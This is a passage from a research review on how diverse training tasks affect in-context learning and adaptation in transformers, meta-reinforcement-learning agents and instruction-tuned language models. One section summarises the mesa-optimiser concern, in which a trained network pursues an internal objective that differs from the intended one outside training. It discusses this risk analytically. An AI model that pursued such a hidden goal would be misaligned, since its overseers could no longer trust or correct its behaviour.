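Attention can also fit a rule to the examples. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single layer of simplified attention can carry out a step of gradient descent while its weights stay fixed. The step updates a small temporary model that exists only in the activations.

Suppose the prompt contains N examples, each with an input $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$, and the temporary model predicts answers as $w^\top x$. Its error on the examples is

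$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w^\top x_i-y_i)^2$$

If w starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with step size η changes it to $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for a new input x is then

$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^\top x)$$

A simplified attention head computes the same thing if its query is x, its keys are the inputs $x_i$ and its values are the answers $y_i$ multiplied by η/N. This head is simplified because it weights each value by the raw match between query and key. Ordinary attention first applies softmax to the matches, so that the weights are positive and sum to one.

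For example, suppose the rule is y = 2x and the examples (x, y) are (1, 2) and (2, 4). For the new input 3, attention adds 2 × (1 × 3) and 4 × (2 × 3) to get 30. With η = 0.4, it multiplies 30 by 0.4/2 to get 6, the correct answer. Gradient descent changes w from 0 to 2, so its prediction is also 2 × 3 = 6.

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained such a layer on random linear functions of ten variables, using new functions at every training step. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand. Because they checked the weights as well as the predictions, this is unusually direct evidence that ordinary training can produce a learning procedure.

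A fixed step size fails on larger inputs but can handle larger coefficients. If the examples are instead x = 2, y = 4 and x = 4, y = 8, the rule is still y = 2x, but the same step changes w to 8, four times the correct value. If the inputs stay at 1 and 2 and the rule becomes y = 4x, the step gives exactly 4. The trained layer lost accuracy on larger inputs just as gradient descent did. A fixed step size may also explain why Garg and colleagues' transformer handled tripled coefficients much better than tripled inputs, although that network was more complex.

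With more layers, a transformer can take several steps of gradient descent. Trained networks with two and five layers did better than two and five steps of ordinary gradient descent, respectively, and closely matched a version that also transforms the inputs at each step. Adding layers that process each position separately let a network learn sine waves by fitting a linear model to features learned in training, much as in the shared-feature theory.

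Von Oswald and colleagues also suggest that the copying done by an induction head is a special case of this fitting procedure. If each $x_i$ is a token and $y_i$ is the token after it, the equation adds up the earlier tokens, giving more weight to those that followed a token like the current one. When inputs and answers were given as separate tokens, a trained two-layer network seemed to use its first layer to join each input to its answer, much as an induction head relies on an earlier head.

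Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues independently showed in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) that transformers can carry out gradient descent with a more complicated arrangement of several layers. They found that small networks behaved like gradient descent and larger ones more like least squares. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that training may still not find the weights for such an algorithm.

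### Do language models work this way?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that these results may not apply to language models. The networks in the experiments trained only on the kind of task they were later tested on, while language models train on ordinary text, so the two may not learn from examples in the same way.

Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA-7B's weights with those in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues. At the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in some of the construction's weight matrices would be zero, while the model's real weights are much less sparse. This is weak evidence that LLaMA-7B does a different calculation, because expressing the same calculation in different coordinates can fill the matrices with non-zero numbers.

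Changing the order of the examples is a better test. A gradient step on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, but when Shen and colleagues rearranged eight examples, LLaMA's answers changed considerably. They changed more than the answers from versions of LLaMA fine-tuned with methods that do depend on order. This rules out an exact match with the simple equation above, though a model could still approximate it while giving more weight to some positions.

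Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA on the same examples it had received in the prompt. Fine-tuning and in-context learning produced different accuracy and favoured different words. After fine-tuning on eight news articles, the model classified articles by topic with 42% accuracy. It took 512 articles to reach 69%, which in-context learning roughly matched with far fewer. In-context learning probably needed fewer because the model had already learned the topics and only had to recognise the task.

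This is good evidence that in-context learning differs from ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. It is weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' proposal, which concerns a small temporary model inside the network. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate such a model by fine-tuning selected weights in one layer, but acknowledged that they could not search everywhere it might be. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent "remains an open hypothesis".

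*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the proposal from simplified attention to softmax attention. It argues that transformers with softmax attention may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent, which replaces the product $x_i^\top x$ with a more flexible measure of similarity. This would make the mechanism more plausible in real transformers, but it would not address Shen and colleagues' main objection, which is about what training on text produces.

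If language models do fit temporary models to the examples in their prompts, that would be task learning, since the coefficients come from the prompt. It would still fall short of general reasoning, because training determines the features and the kind of rule the procedure can fit. In the network that Kwon and colleagues analysed, training also made the procedure ignore directions that no training task had used. A function vector can only trigger procedures the model already has. A general reasoner would also have to work out which procedure an unfamiliar problem needs, or devise one, and none of these mechanisms explains how a network could do that.

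### General reasoning and learned search

Shah also connected GPT-3 to inner alignment, a concern in AI safety that Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities, such as actions or plans, for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A chess program that compares moves by scoring the resulting positions is an optimiser, but one that looks up its moves in a table is not.

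Gradient descent is an optimiser, and it might produce a network that is also an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective a mesa-objective. The mesa-objective could match the intended objective during training but differ from it elsewhere. The network would then pursue the wrong goal competently in a new situation.

Shah thought GPT-3 gave some support to this concern. He took it as evidence that networks learn to "reason generally", but not that they learn to "perform search" in pursuit of a mesa-objective. A network can have either ability without the other. It might apply the right method to many kinds of problem without scoring alternatives, or search effectively for good moves in a single game.

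Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimisers because these networks reduce an error on the examples by gradient descent. Nobody programmed this internal optimisation, so it shows that ordinary training can produce one. But a single layer only computes a weighted sum, which we can describe as one step towards a lower error or as an average based on similarity. The objective, to fit the examples in the current prompt, is also harmless in itself. It is what training rewarded, and the temporary model disappears with the prompt.

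Shah's distinction still seems right, though the mechanisms found so far only modestly support his claim about general reasoning. Copying a continuation and triggering a stored procedure don't involve comparing plans, and fitting a line to a few points involves no goal beyond the prompt. Most of these studies used short tasks and fairly small models, so they cannot rule out search in other networks. Better evidence for a mesa-objective would be an internal score for possible actions that stayed the same across many tasks, especially if changing that score changed the network's actions.

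## Reinforcement-learning agents trained in many environments

In most of the experiments so far, the researcher chose the examples and the network only had to use them. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to gather its own evidence, and it usually gives up some time or reward to do so. This is a harder test of the conjecture, because quick adaptation now includes deciding what to find out. Reinforcement learning trains such agents without showing them correct outputs. The agent acts and receives rewards, and gradient descent changes its weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

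### Learning to explore

*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) extended the recurrent design of Hochreiter and colleagues to reinforcement learning. At each step, the network receives its current observation, its previous action and the resulting reward. The program draws an environment at random and lets the agent act in it, often over several attempts. The agent's memory carries over from one attempt to the next, and the program clears it only when the environment changes.

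The outer loop maximises the total reward from all the attempts in an environment, so a poor first attempt can be worthwhile if it provides information that improves the later ones. Training therefore favours weights that make the agent explore when this increases the total reward, even though nobody programs it to explore.

Two-armed bandits show how this works. Suppose each slot machine, or arm, pays 1 or nothing, and its chance of paying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After s rewards in n pulls, the expected payout of an arm is

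$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

A series of pulls might go like this:

| Pull | Left arm's expected payout | Right arm's expected payout | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Left | Nothing |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Right | Reward |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Right | Reward |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.75 | Right | Nothing |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.60 | Right | |

Here the agent can choose the arm with the higher expected payout. But suppose the left arm has paid 6 times in 10 pulls and the agent has never tried the right one. The expected payouts are 7/12 and 1/2, so trying the right arm lowers the expected payout of that pull by 1/12. If the right arm pays, its expected payout rises to 2/3 and the agent can stay with it. If it doesn't, the agent can go back to the left arm. Each later pull then pays 5/8 on average, 1/24 more than if the agent had stayed with the left arm, so trying the right arm once raises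 the expected total if more than two pulls remain after it. A good strategy therefore depends on how many pulls are left, and Wang and colleagues gave their network the number of the current pull.

They trained a small LSTM on 20,000 of these bandits, with 100 pulls each, and tested it on new ones with its weights fixed. It did better than two standard bandit algorithms but worse than Gittins indices, which give the Bayesian optimum. Without the reward in its input, the network did no better than chance, which confirms that it was adapting to each bandit from the rewards it received.

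The network can also learn what the bandits have in common. In one family, one arm gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, like the two coins in the theory of mixtures, so a single pull is nearly enough to tell them apart. Networks trained on families with linked arms performed about as well as Gittins indices on such bandits, but on independent arms they did worse than networks trained on independent arms. Training that sped up adaptation to one family made it worse on another, as with the sparse functions of Yadlowsky and colleagues.

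A bandit with eleven arms required the agent to sacrifice immediate reward for information. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1, and the position of the best arm changed from one bandit to the next. The eleventh arm gave at most 1, but the amount indicated which arm was best. With five pulls, an agent that tries the ordinary arms one by one can expect a total reward of about 11, while an agent that starts with the eleventh arm can expect about 20.5. The trained network learned to start with the eleventh arm.

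With 5 arms and 10 pulls, the network trained by Duan and colleagues collected an average reward of 6.7, slightly more than the 6.6 of an approximate Gittins method. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it collected 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins method and 249.6 for random choices. When they trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method, it matched that method's performance. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it. This is evidence against a strong version of the sufficiency claim, even for a task family this simple.

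### XLand and the Adaptive Agent

In 2021 DeepMind built XLand, a simulated 3D world that generates a far wider range of tasks than bandit problems, which differ only in a few numbers. Each task combines a landscape, a goal and sometimes other players. The agent sees the world in the first person. Goals are relations among players and objects, such as holding a black cube or keeping a sphere near a pyramid.

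DeepMind's 2021 paper on XLand, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, reported that its agents could play games missing from their training without any further learning. However, the new games used the same basic parts as the old ones. In the terms of the previous sections, the agents could handle new combinations, but this did not show that they could handle new families. The work also focused on how well agents did at their first attempt, so it provided little evidence about learning from experience in a new game.

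*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) took up that question with the Adaptive Agent, or AdA. DeepMind trained AdA in a new version of XLand, which added rules by which objects turn into other objects. For instance, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, they might vanish and leave a purple cube behind. Some or all of the rules can be hidden, so the agent has to experiment, as in the interactive puzzle games on which researchers now test language models.

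The generator works backwards from a goal. It adds a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger in order, up to ten irrelevant objects, and some rules that destroy things the agent needs. More than 10^40 tasks are possible. Bauer and colleagues generated 25 billion of them for training by combining 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 sets of goals and rules. An attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. During training, AdA had one to six attempts at each task. The world reset after each attempt, but AdA kept its memory of earlier attempts at the task.

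Bauer and colleagues credit three ingredients for AdA's adaptation:

- reinforcement learning over a vast, smooth and diverse range of tasks, with memory that lasts across attempts
- a large transformer as that memory
- an automatic curriculum, which selects tasks at the edge of what the agent can do

The curriculum keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks on which the agent badly misjudged its future rewards in its final attempt. A large error at that point suggests the agent has not yet mastered the task. Tasks with larger errors replace those with smaller ones, so the archive changes as the agent improves.

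### How AdA compared with people

In a hand-designed task called "Wrong Pair Disappears", AdA had to hold a black cube that didn't exist at the start. One hidden rule created the cube and another destroyed the objects needed to make it. With one or two attempts, AdA tried different pairs and found either the solution or a dead end. With more attempts, it went straight to the right objects and combined them faster. After eight attempts, it did almost as well as a version of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks.

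Bauer and colleagues gave 30 hand-designed tasks to 100 people, who had first practised XLand's controls and general mechanics on 23 other tasks. Because people remember tasks they have played, each player was given each task only once, with a set number of attempts between one and eight. The median scores of both AdA and the players rose with more attempts, and AdA's rose at least as steeply.

This is good evidence that AdA adapts within minutes, but the comparison with people has limits. Players complained of lag, and the controls made some tasks hard for them. Prior experience also differed, since the players had a lifetime of handling objects and AdA had trained for 100 billion steps in XLand. If each step is one observation, at 7.5 observations a second, that is more than 400 years of play. AdA therefore matched people's speed at adapting to a new task (the inner loop) after more training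 (the outer loop) than any person could go through.

### What AdA had not seen

The main test used 1,000 generated tasks with landscapes and combinations of goal and rules that had not occurred in training. AdA scored higher with more attempts on over 80% of these tasks. It also kept improving up to 13 attempts, although it had never had more than six in training.

But the test tasks came from the same generator, with four shapes, three colours and a handful of relations such as "near" and "hold". The hand-designed tasks used these parts in less typical ways. In one, called "Spacer Tool", the player had to use one object as a tool to move another. AdA failed at this task, which people could do, and Bauer and colleagues note that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. So AdA had trained with all the parts it needed but lacked practice at using them in this way. Some of the small transformers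 that learned lines and waves had also failed to combine familiar parts.

AdA did handle one kind of input that was absent from its training. When an expert agent controlled AdA's body during the first attempt, AdA did better on later attempts than it did without the demonstration, though not as well as the expert.

### Which ingredients mattered

Bauer and colleagues also varied the parts of the design one at a time, including the number of training tasks, which is the comparison most relevant to the causal claim. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks scored higher than agents of the same size trained on a pool of 200 million, especially on the harder test tasks, and the difference was greater for the larger network. This supports the claim in a setting much richer than regression. However, the smaller pool had both fewer landscapes and fewer games, so the comparison does not show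 which kind of variety helped. They also did only one training run per setting in these comparisons, because they saw little variation between runs.

Increasing the transformer from 6 million to 265 million weights also raised scores, especially when the agent had more attempts. Similarly, in the GPT-3 experiments, larger models gained more from additional examples. Giving the agent a longer memory had a similar effect, and it helped even when the shorter memory should already have covered every attempt.

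Adaptation depended on the type of memory. A plain recurrent network of the same total size failed to adapt, although such networks had been enough for bandit problems. Adding attention to the network recovered most of the transformer's performance, which is consistent with Kirsch and colleagues' findings about memory.

Diverse tasks alone were not enough to train AdA well. Agents that drew tasks uniformly from the pool did much worse than agents with a curriculum, because most random tasks were too easy or too hard to learn from. The largest network, when trained from scratch, also did worse than a network less than a tenth of its size. It overtook that network only when it spent its first 4 billion steps partly learning to imitate a teacher, a smaller agent that had already been trained. The list of three ingredients leaves out this teacher. AdA is therefore evidence that gradient descent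 on diverse tasks can produce quick adaptation, but its training was far from "regular".

### Testing agents on different games and tasks

Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, objected that researchers had mostly tested meta-reinforcement learning on variations of a single task, such as running forwards instead of backwards. They used harder tests to compare it with a simpler method, which trains one network on all the training tasks at once, with no special preparation for adaptation, and then fine-tunes it on a new task.

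Their easiest test used levels of Coinrun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, always for 100 million steps, and tested them on 20 new levels. Plain training followed by fine-tuning worked best each time. More training levels improved both the agent's score before fine-tuning and its progress during fine-tuning. Because the amount of training was constant, this is further evidence for the causal claim. Duan and colleagues' recurrent agent did not improve on new levels.

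In the next test, an agent learned ten tasks with a simulated robot arm and then had to learn an eleventh, with rewards only for success. Fine-tuning did as well as Reptile, a method similar to MAML, and much better than training from scratch. An agent trained with a method called PEARL hardly improved on the new task. Like AdA, it adapts by summarising its recent experience while its weights stay fixed.

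Atari games were the hardest test because their images, controls and goals all differ. After training on up to ten games, agents had 100,000 steps to learn a new one. Results varied widely between games, and an agent trained from scratch was competitive overall. Training on other games therefore did not give agents the reliable advantage on a new game that the claim of quick adaptation requires.

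Mandi and colleagues explain PEARL's failure convincingly. Their training tasks looked so different that the agent could identify its task from one picture. It never had to infer the task from experience, so it did not learn to. The theory of mixtures predicts the same result, since a Bayesian predictor that identifies the task at once has nothing left to infer. Making tasks more different can therefore remove the pressure to learn in context, unless each task also has hidden features that the agent must discover.

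The results do not show that meta-reinforcement learning generally fails on dissimilar tasks. Mandi and colleagues tested the recurrent agent only on Coinrun, and they acknowledged that the robot and Atari experiments had few training tasks. Kirsch and colleagues had needed thousands of tasks before general learning appeared. The fine-tuned agents also adapted slowly, taking up to 2 million steps to learn a new Coinrun level, whereas AdA needed only a few attempts at a new task. But AdA's billions of training tasks were all alike in important ways. Testing the conjecture would require training on many tasks that are very different from one another.

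### Why unlike tasks are hard to train together

Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024), in *AMAGO-2*, describe a "multi-task barrier" to training one agent on many different tasks. Adding a very different game to an agent's training makes it no harder for the agent to tell which game it is playing, but the agent must also learn a second, mostly unrelated set of rewards. This can hurt its performance more than any shared knowledge helps. The barrier appears with far fewer tasks than an agent would need to learn to adapt to new ones.

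Part of the problem is that games are scored on different scales. Reinforcement-learning agents usually learn to predict their future reward, and training penalises the square of the error. If a typical score is 10,000 in one game and 10 in another, an error of 10% adds 1,000,000 to the loss in the first game and only 1 in the second. The updates made by gradient descent then depend almost entirely on the first game. Rescaling each game separately would fix this, but it requires knowing which games there are and which one is being played, information that an agent in an open-ended world would not have.

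Grigsby and colleagues instead divided the range of possible values into bins, spaced more widely for large values, and trained the network to assign probability to the correct bins. The same relative error then adds about the same amount to the loss in every game. To choose actions, the network learned to imitate its own past actions whenever it estimated that they were better than its current choices on average. All of these actions counted equally, regardless of how much better they were.

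These changes significantly improved performance on mixtures of games and robot tasks, which is good evidence that the imbalance had been limiting the agents. The improvements don't show that the agents could adapt to entirely new tasks. One of the test suites has 45 training tasks and reserves 5 others to test such adaptation, but Grigsby and colleagues considered it unrealistic to learn this ability from only 45 tasks.

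Newt, a 2025 agent, was trained on 200 control tasks with many different simulated bodies. It first learned from demonstrations, and it received a written instruction for each task, which gave it information about the current task that Grigsby and colleagues withheld from their agents. Newt adapted quickly to some tasks outside its training set. But 200 tasks is still very few, and because Newt used demonstrations, its results are weak evidence about what task diversity can do alone.

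### Three kinds of diversity in Banyan

All the agents in these studies stopped training before they met the new tasks, or trained on one new task and then stopped. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, asked what happens when the training tasks keep changing and the weights keep changing too. (This Shah is Neil, not Rohin.)

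They built Banyan, a small grid world in which the agent combines and transforms objects to make a goal object. It sees the whole grid and the goal but not the recipe. A recipe is a tree, with the starting objects as leaves and the goal as the root. The researchers can control three kinds of diversity separately:

| What varies | What the agent has to do differently |
|---|---|
| Layout (walls and positions of objects) | Take a different route |
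| Objects in the recipe | Use other objects in the same sequence of steps |
| Shape of the recipe | Carry out a different sequence of steps |

Particular objects always combine or transform in the same way, so the agent can reuse what it learns about them. Each set of tasks also contains easier versions of its longest recipes, which serve as a curriculum.

In the first experiment, Seth and colleagues trained agents on one set of tasks and then on another, for 100 million steps each. They varied one kind of diversity at a time in the first set, using up to 10,000 layouts, 10,000 choices of objects or 256 recipe shapes. The second set was always the same size and contained only new items of that kind. They measured the transfer gap, the agent's success rate at the start of the second set minus its success rate at the end of the first.

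With little diversity, the agent's success dropped sharply when it moved from the old tasks to the new ones. As any of the three kinds of diversity increased, this drop shrank towards zero. The result held for two learning algorithms. Because the number of training steps stayed fixed, it is some of the clearest evidence in reinforcement learning that diversity itself improves adaptation to new tasks.

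Varying the recipe shapes also made training on the second set less harmful to the agent's performance on the first. With enough shapes, that training could even improve performance on the first set. Seth and colleagues suggest this is because an agent can apply the same sequence of steps to new layouts and objects, but has to learn more about how steps fit together when the shapes vary.

### Ten sets of tasks in a row

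The second experiment trained on ten sets in succession, again for 100 million steps each. Each set had as many layouts as recipe shapes, from 1 to 256 of each. More diversity again made each change of set smoother but did not produce the best learner. The table shows the success rate at the end of training on the tenth set.

| Layouts and recipe shapes in each set | Success on the tenth set |
|---|---|
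| 16 | 94% |
| 32 | 89% |
| 64 | 87% |
| 128 | 83% |
| 256 | 81% |

With 16 of each, agents got better at learning over time, and their final success rose from 69% on the first set to 94% on the tenth. With 256 of each, final success rose only from 79% on the third set to 81% on the tenth. But these agents kept improving on the first set, from 77% to 93%, without training on it again.

Seth and colleagues conclude that further training refined the agents' knowledge of what all the sets had in common but taught them little that was specific to the new ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, because knowledge common to all the sets should have helped as much on the tenth set as on the first. They also hypothesize, but have not tested, that features learned early shape everything the agents learn later, which could explain why the agents did best on the tasks they trained on first.

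The fixed training budget may also have contributed. With 16 layouts and 16 shapes, 100 million steps allow about 390,000 for each combination, compared with about 1,500 when there are 256 of each. The agents with the most diverse tasks therefore practised each one much less, which could explain their lower success on new sets, but not their steady improvement on the first. Training for longer on each set would help separate the two effects.

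The plateau still appeared with larger networks, with a transformer memory, and with each of three continual-learning methods, including occasionally returning to earlier sets. The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, a physics simulation with very different tasks, although success rates there were lower. Most of these experiments had only three runs per setting, and Seth and colleagues did not try combining the remedies. They note that much larger networks might behave differently.

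### Adapting with fixed weights and continuing to learn

AdA and the Banyan agents adapted in different ways. AdA kept what it discovered about a task in its activations, while its weights stayed the same. The Banyan agents lost their memory at the end of every attempt, so they could carry learning from one attempt to the next only through changes to their weights. Banyan's results therefore do not contradict AdA's, because an agent can be very good at working out a new task in its memory and still be poor at learning a long series of new tasks by updating its weights.

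The conjecture does not specify whether "quick adaptation" means adapting with fixed weights or through further training. Most of the evidence for it, from the LSTMs of 2001 to GPT-3, concerns networks with fixed weights. Such a network needs only one good learning procedure, which it can apply to each new task. Further training changes the weights that store this procedure and everything else the network has learned, so the features that made the network adaptable can also limit what it learns next.

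The difference matters in practice because memory is temporary. If AdA met "Wrong Pair Disappears" again after its memory was cleared, it would have to rediscover the right pair. An agent doing the chief executive's job that Ngo describes would have to adapt to an unfamiliar firm within weeks and also build on what it learned there for years. It could do this with a very long memory or by continuing to train. Banyan suggests that the diverse training that helps the agent start well could make further training less effective.

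## Language models trained deliberately on many tasks

XLand and Banyan let researchers choose and count the training tasks, which nobody can do with web text. From 2021, several groups did the same for language. They took a model already trained on web text, trained it further on a list of tasks and tested it on tasks they had left out. Pretraining had already exposed the model to an unknown range of tasks, so the further training may have given it a new ability or only made an existing one easier to use.

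### Tasks phrased as instructions

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Jason Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 language datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset and fine-tuned a model with 137 billion weights on the resulting data to produce FLAN. For each cluster they wanted to test, they fine-tuned a separate copy without any datasets of that type. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples in the prompt, though the researchers had picked the best instruction for each dataset where they could.

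They then held out three clusters and trained on between one and seven of the others. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven. Every run used the same number of training steps, but each new cluster also added new examples. The researchers added the clusters in only one order, starting with those that had the most tasks, so the gain may depend on which clusters they added as well as how many.

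Much of FLAN's gain came from learning to follow instructions. When Wei and colleagues trained the model on the same datasets without instructions, it did much worse on held-out clusters, although the tasks were just as varied. Instruction tuning also did little for tasks that amount to finishing a sentence or passage, where an instruction is almost redundant. FLAN beat the original model on only three of seven such tests. The tuning was also short, using about 250 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of the 2.5 trillion used in pretraining. It seems unlikely that so little training produced general reasoning, so FLAN had probably learned to apply existing abilities on request.

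Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at held-out tasks, and suggested that the training tasks had used up the small models' capacity. But Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained on a similar mixture and found gains even with 3 billion weights. They pointed out that their base model had first learned to fill in missing pieces of text, and that their instructions were more varied because 36 contributors had written them. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't always harm small models, and either difference could explain why it helped in this case.

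Their main model, T0, had 11 billion weights and was trained without any datasets from four types of task. It matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets of those types, with about a sixteenth of the weights. Median scores rose when the researchers increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55, but the added datasets were well-known benchmarks, so their quality may have mattered more than their number. The researchers tested the effect of wording more cleanly, by keeping the datasets and number of training steps fixed. Training on an average of 5.7 instructions per dataset instead of one raised the median score on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets.

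Sanh and colleagues also questioned how far language models learn tasks as a by-product of training on ordinary text. Many web pages are lists of trivia questions with their answers, the same data a researcher would use to train a model to answer questions.

### From dozens of tasks to 1,800

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, collected 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors. They tested models on 119 English tasks from categories they had kept out of training, scoring answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a reference answer. Each doubling of the number of training tasks, up to 757, raised the score by roughly the same amount. Adding tasks also added data, but using more than 64 examples per task made almost no difference, so the extra data is unlikely to have caused the gain. This is the strongest evidence from an instruction-tuning experiment that training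 on more tasks improves performance on new kinds of tasks.

Task variety could also make up for a model's smaller size. A model trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, nearly matching the 48.4 of a model about four times larger trained on 128 tasks.

The models learned to use the kind of help they were given in training, which was a written definition of each task for some and two worked examples for others.

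| Training | Tested with a definition | Tested with two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 |
| Two examples only | 22.4 | 49.3 |

A general ability to work out what a new task requires should not depend so much on how the task is presented. Models trained with both definitions and examples handled changes in format much better.

In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained models of five sizes on random subsets of Google's Flan 2022 collection, from eight tasks up to the full set of about 1,800. One of their tests was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, which was not in the training data. MMLU scores rose steadily with each doubling of the number of training tasks, and only the smallest model peaked before the end. Scores on eight tasks that were in every training set instead peaked at around 200 training tasks and then fell, although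 larger models peaked later and lost less.

The number of tasks is a poor measure of diversity. Longpre and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-weight model on several collections of tasks. It scored 35.6 on MMLU after training on Super-NaturalInstructions, which has about 1,600 tasks, but 41.4 after training on the original FLAN collection, which has 62 datasets. Format may explain part of the difference, because FLAN's classification prompts list the possible answers, as MMLU's multiple-choice questions do.

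Reversing a dataset of questions and answers trains a model to write a question that fits a given answer. When Longpre and colleagues removed the reversed tasks from Flan 2022, the model's zero-shot MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 41.7. Removing any other ingredient they tested changed the score less. Since the reversed tasks use the same texts as the originals, a model can apparently benefit from practising more tasks without seeing more subject matter.

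*OPT-IML* (Iyer et al., 2022) varied the number of tasks and the number of task categories separately. Going from 16 to 1,024 tasks improved performance on held-out categories. Adding categories improved zero-shot scores, but few-shot scores were mixed and tended to fall. More categories thus helped the model follow instructions but did not reliably help it learn from examples, an ability closer to what the conjecture predicts.

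### Training on worked examples

MetaICL, the model that hardly reacted to random labels in the 2022 experiments, practises learning from examples directly. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, started with a version of GPT-2 with 770 million weights. Each training sequence contained 16 examples of one task and a seventeenth input, and training maximised

$$P(y_{17}\mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_{16},y_{16},x_{17})$$

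MetaICL trains GPT-2 on 61 tasks by ordinary gradient descent on the probability of the correct answer. Each input includes examples of the task, which rewards learning within a sequence, as in the LSTM experiments of 2001. On 26 new tasks, the original GPT-2 scored 38.2 with 16 examples and MetaICL scored 43.3. Training on the same 61 tasks without examples in the input did little for a model this small, raising GPT-2's zero-shot score only from 34.8 to 35.6.

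Min and colleagues also compared two training sets of 13 tasks each. One contained only sentiment analysis, topic classification and hate-speech detection, while the other added question answering, inference and several other types. On the 26 test tasks, the model scored 38.8 after training on the narrow set, about the same as the original GPT-2, and 45.6 after training on the varied set. The number of training steps was also the same, so the comparison tests diversity directly. But a varied set is also more likely to contain a task that resembles one of the test tasks, so the advantage may come from a few similar training tasks instead of a more general ability to learn.

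Another experiment reduced this overlap by leaving a whole type of task out of training. It used two ways of answering. In the direct method, the model predicts the label from the text. In the reversed method, it estimates how likely the text is given each label and chooses the label with the highest estimate.

| Type left out of training and then tested | Direct: GPT-2 | Direct: MetaICL | Reversed: GPT-2 | Reversed: MetaICL |
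|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 37.4 | 38.1 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Question answering | 40.1 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
| Inference | 34.0 | 49.0 | 39.9 | 54.6 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 33.7 | 33.1 | 45.4 | 52.2 |

With the direct method, MetaICL improved greatly on inference but hardly at all on the other types. With the reversed method, it improved on all four, though only slightly on question answering. The reversed results are fair evidence of transfer to new types of task. But a general ability to learn from examples would be unlikely to depend on the direction of prediction, so the training probably taught something narrower.

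### Odd web tables

In *Few-shot Adaptation Works with UnpredicTable Data*, Jun Shern Chan, Pieler and colleagues (2022) built an extremely diverse set of tasks from web tables. (Stephanie Chan, who led the experiments on bursty data, is a different researcher.) They hid one column of each table and asked the model to predict it from the others, with the remaining rows as examples. One table on Google's support site, for example, lists things a user might want to do, such as report spam, next to how to do them. This produced 413,299 tasks from 23,744 websites.

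They fine-tuned GPT-2 by the MetaICL method on various selections of data and tested it on 52 ordinary language tasks.

| Training data | Average gain in points | Median gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tasks from many websites | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 40 datasets curated by researchers | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Tables from support.google.com | 7.5 | 3.6 |

The training sets in the first two rows had the same number of examples, and the one from the support site had only a fifth as many. Tables from sites about video games also worked about as well as the 5,000 varied tasks. With ten examples per task, using more than 40 tasks did not help, and more than 5,000 made the results worse. Limiting the data to one task per website made little difference.

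Tables about internet cookies were the best training data for sorting news articles by topic. They cannot have taught GPT-2 anything about news, so it must already have learned enough in pretraining. Very different training sets also tended to improve the same tasks, and a fifth of the test tasks accounted for 60–80% of the total improvement. The fine-tuning therefore probably taught GPT-2 to make better use of a prompt with examples, which a narrow dataset can teach. On this view, diversity may still be essential in pretraining, even if it hardly matters in brief fine-tuning afterwards.

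The comparison also favors narrow datasets more than it appears to, because the support site did best of the 20 websites, 30 clusters of similar tables and 20 individual language datasets that Chan and colleagues tried. Others barely helped, and two of the individual datasets made GPT-2 worse. Nobody could have predicted which would do best. When the researchers sorted tasks by apparent quality, those that looked best improved GPT-2 by less than a point more than those that looked worst. A diverse mixture is therefore safer when it is unclear which narrow dataset will work, though Chan and colleagues showed that it is not necessary.

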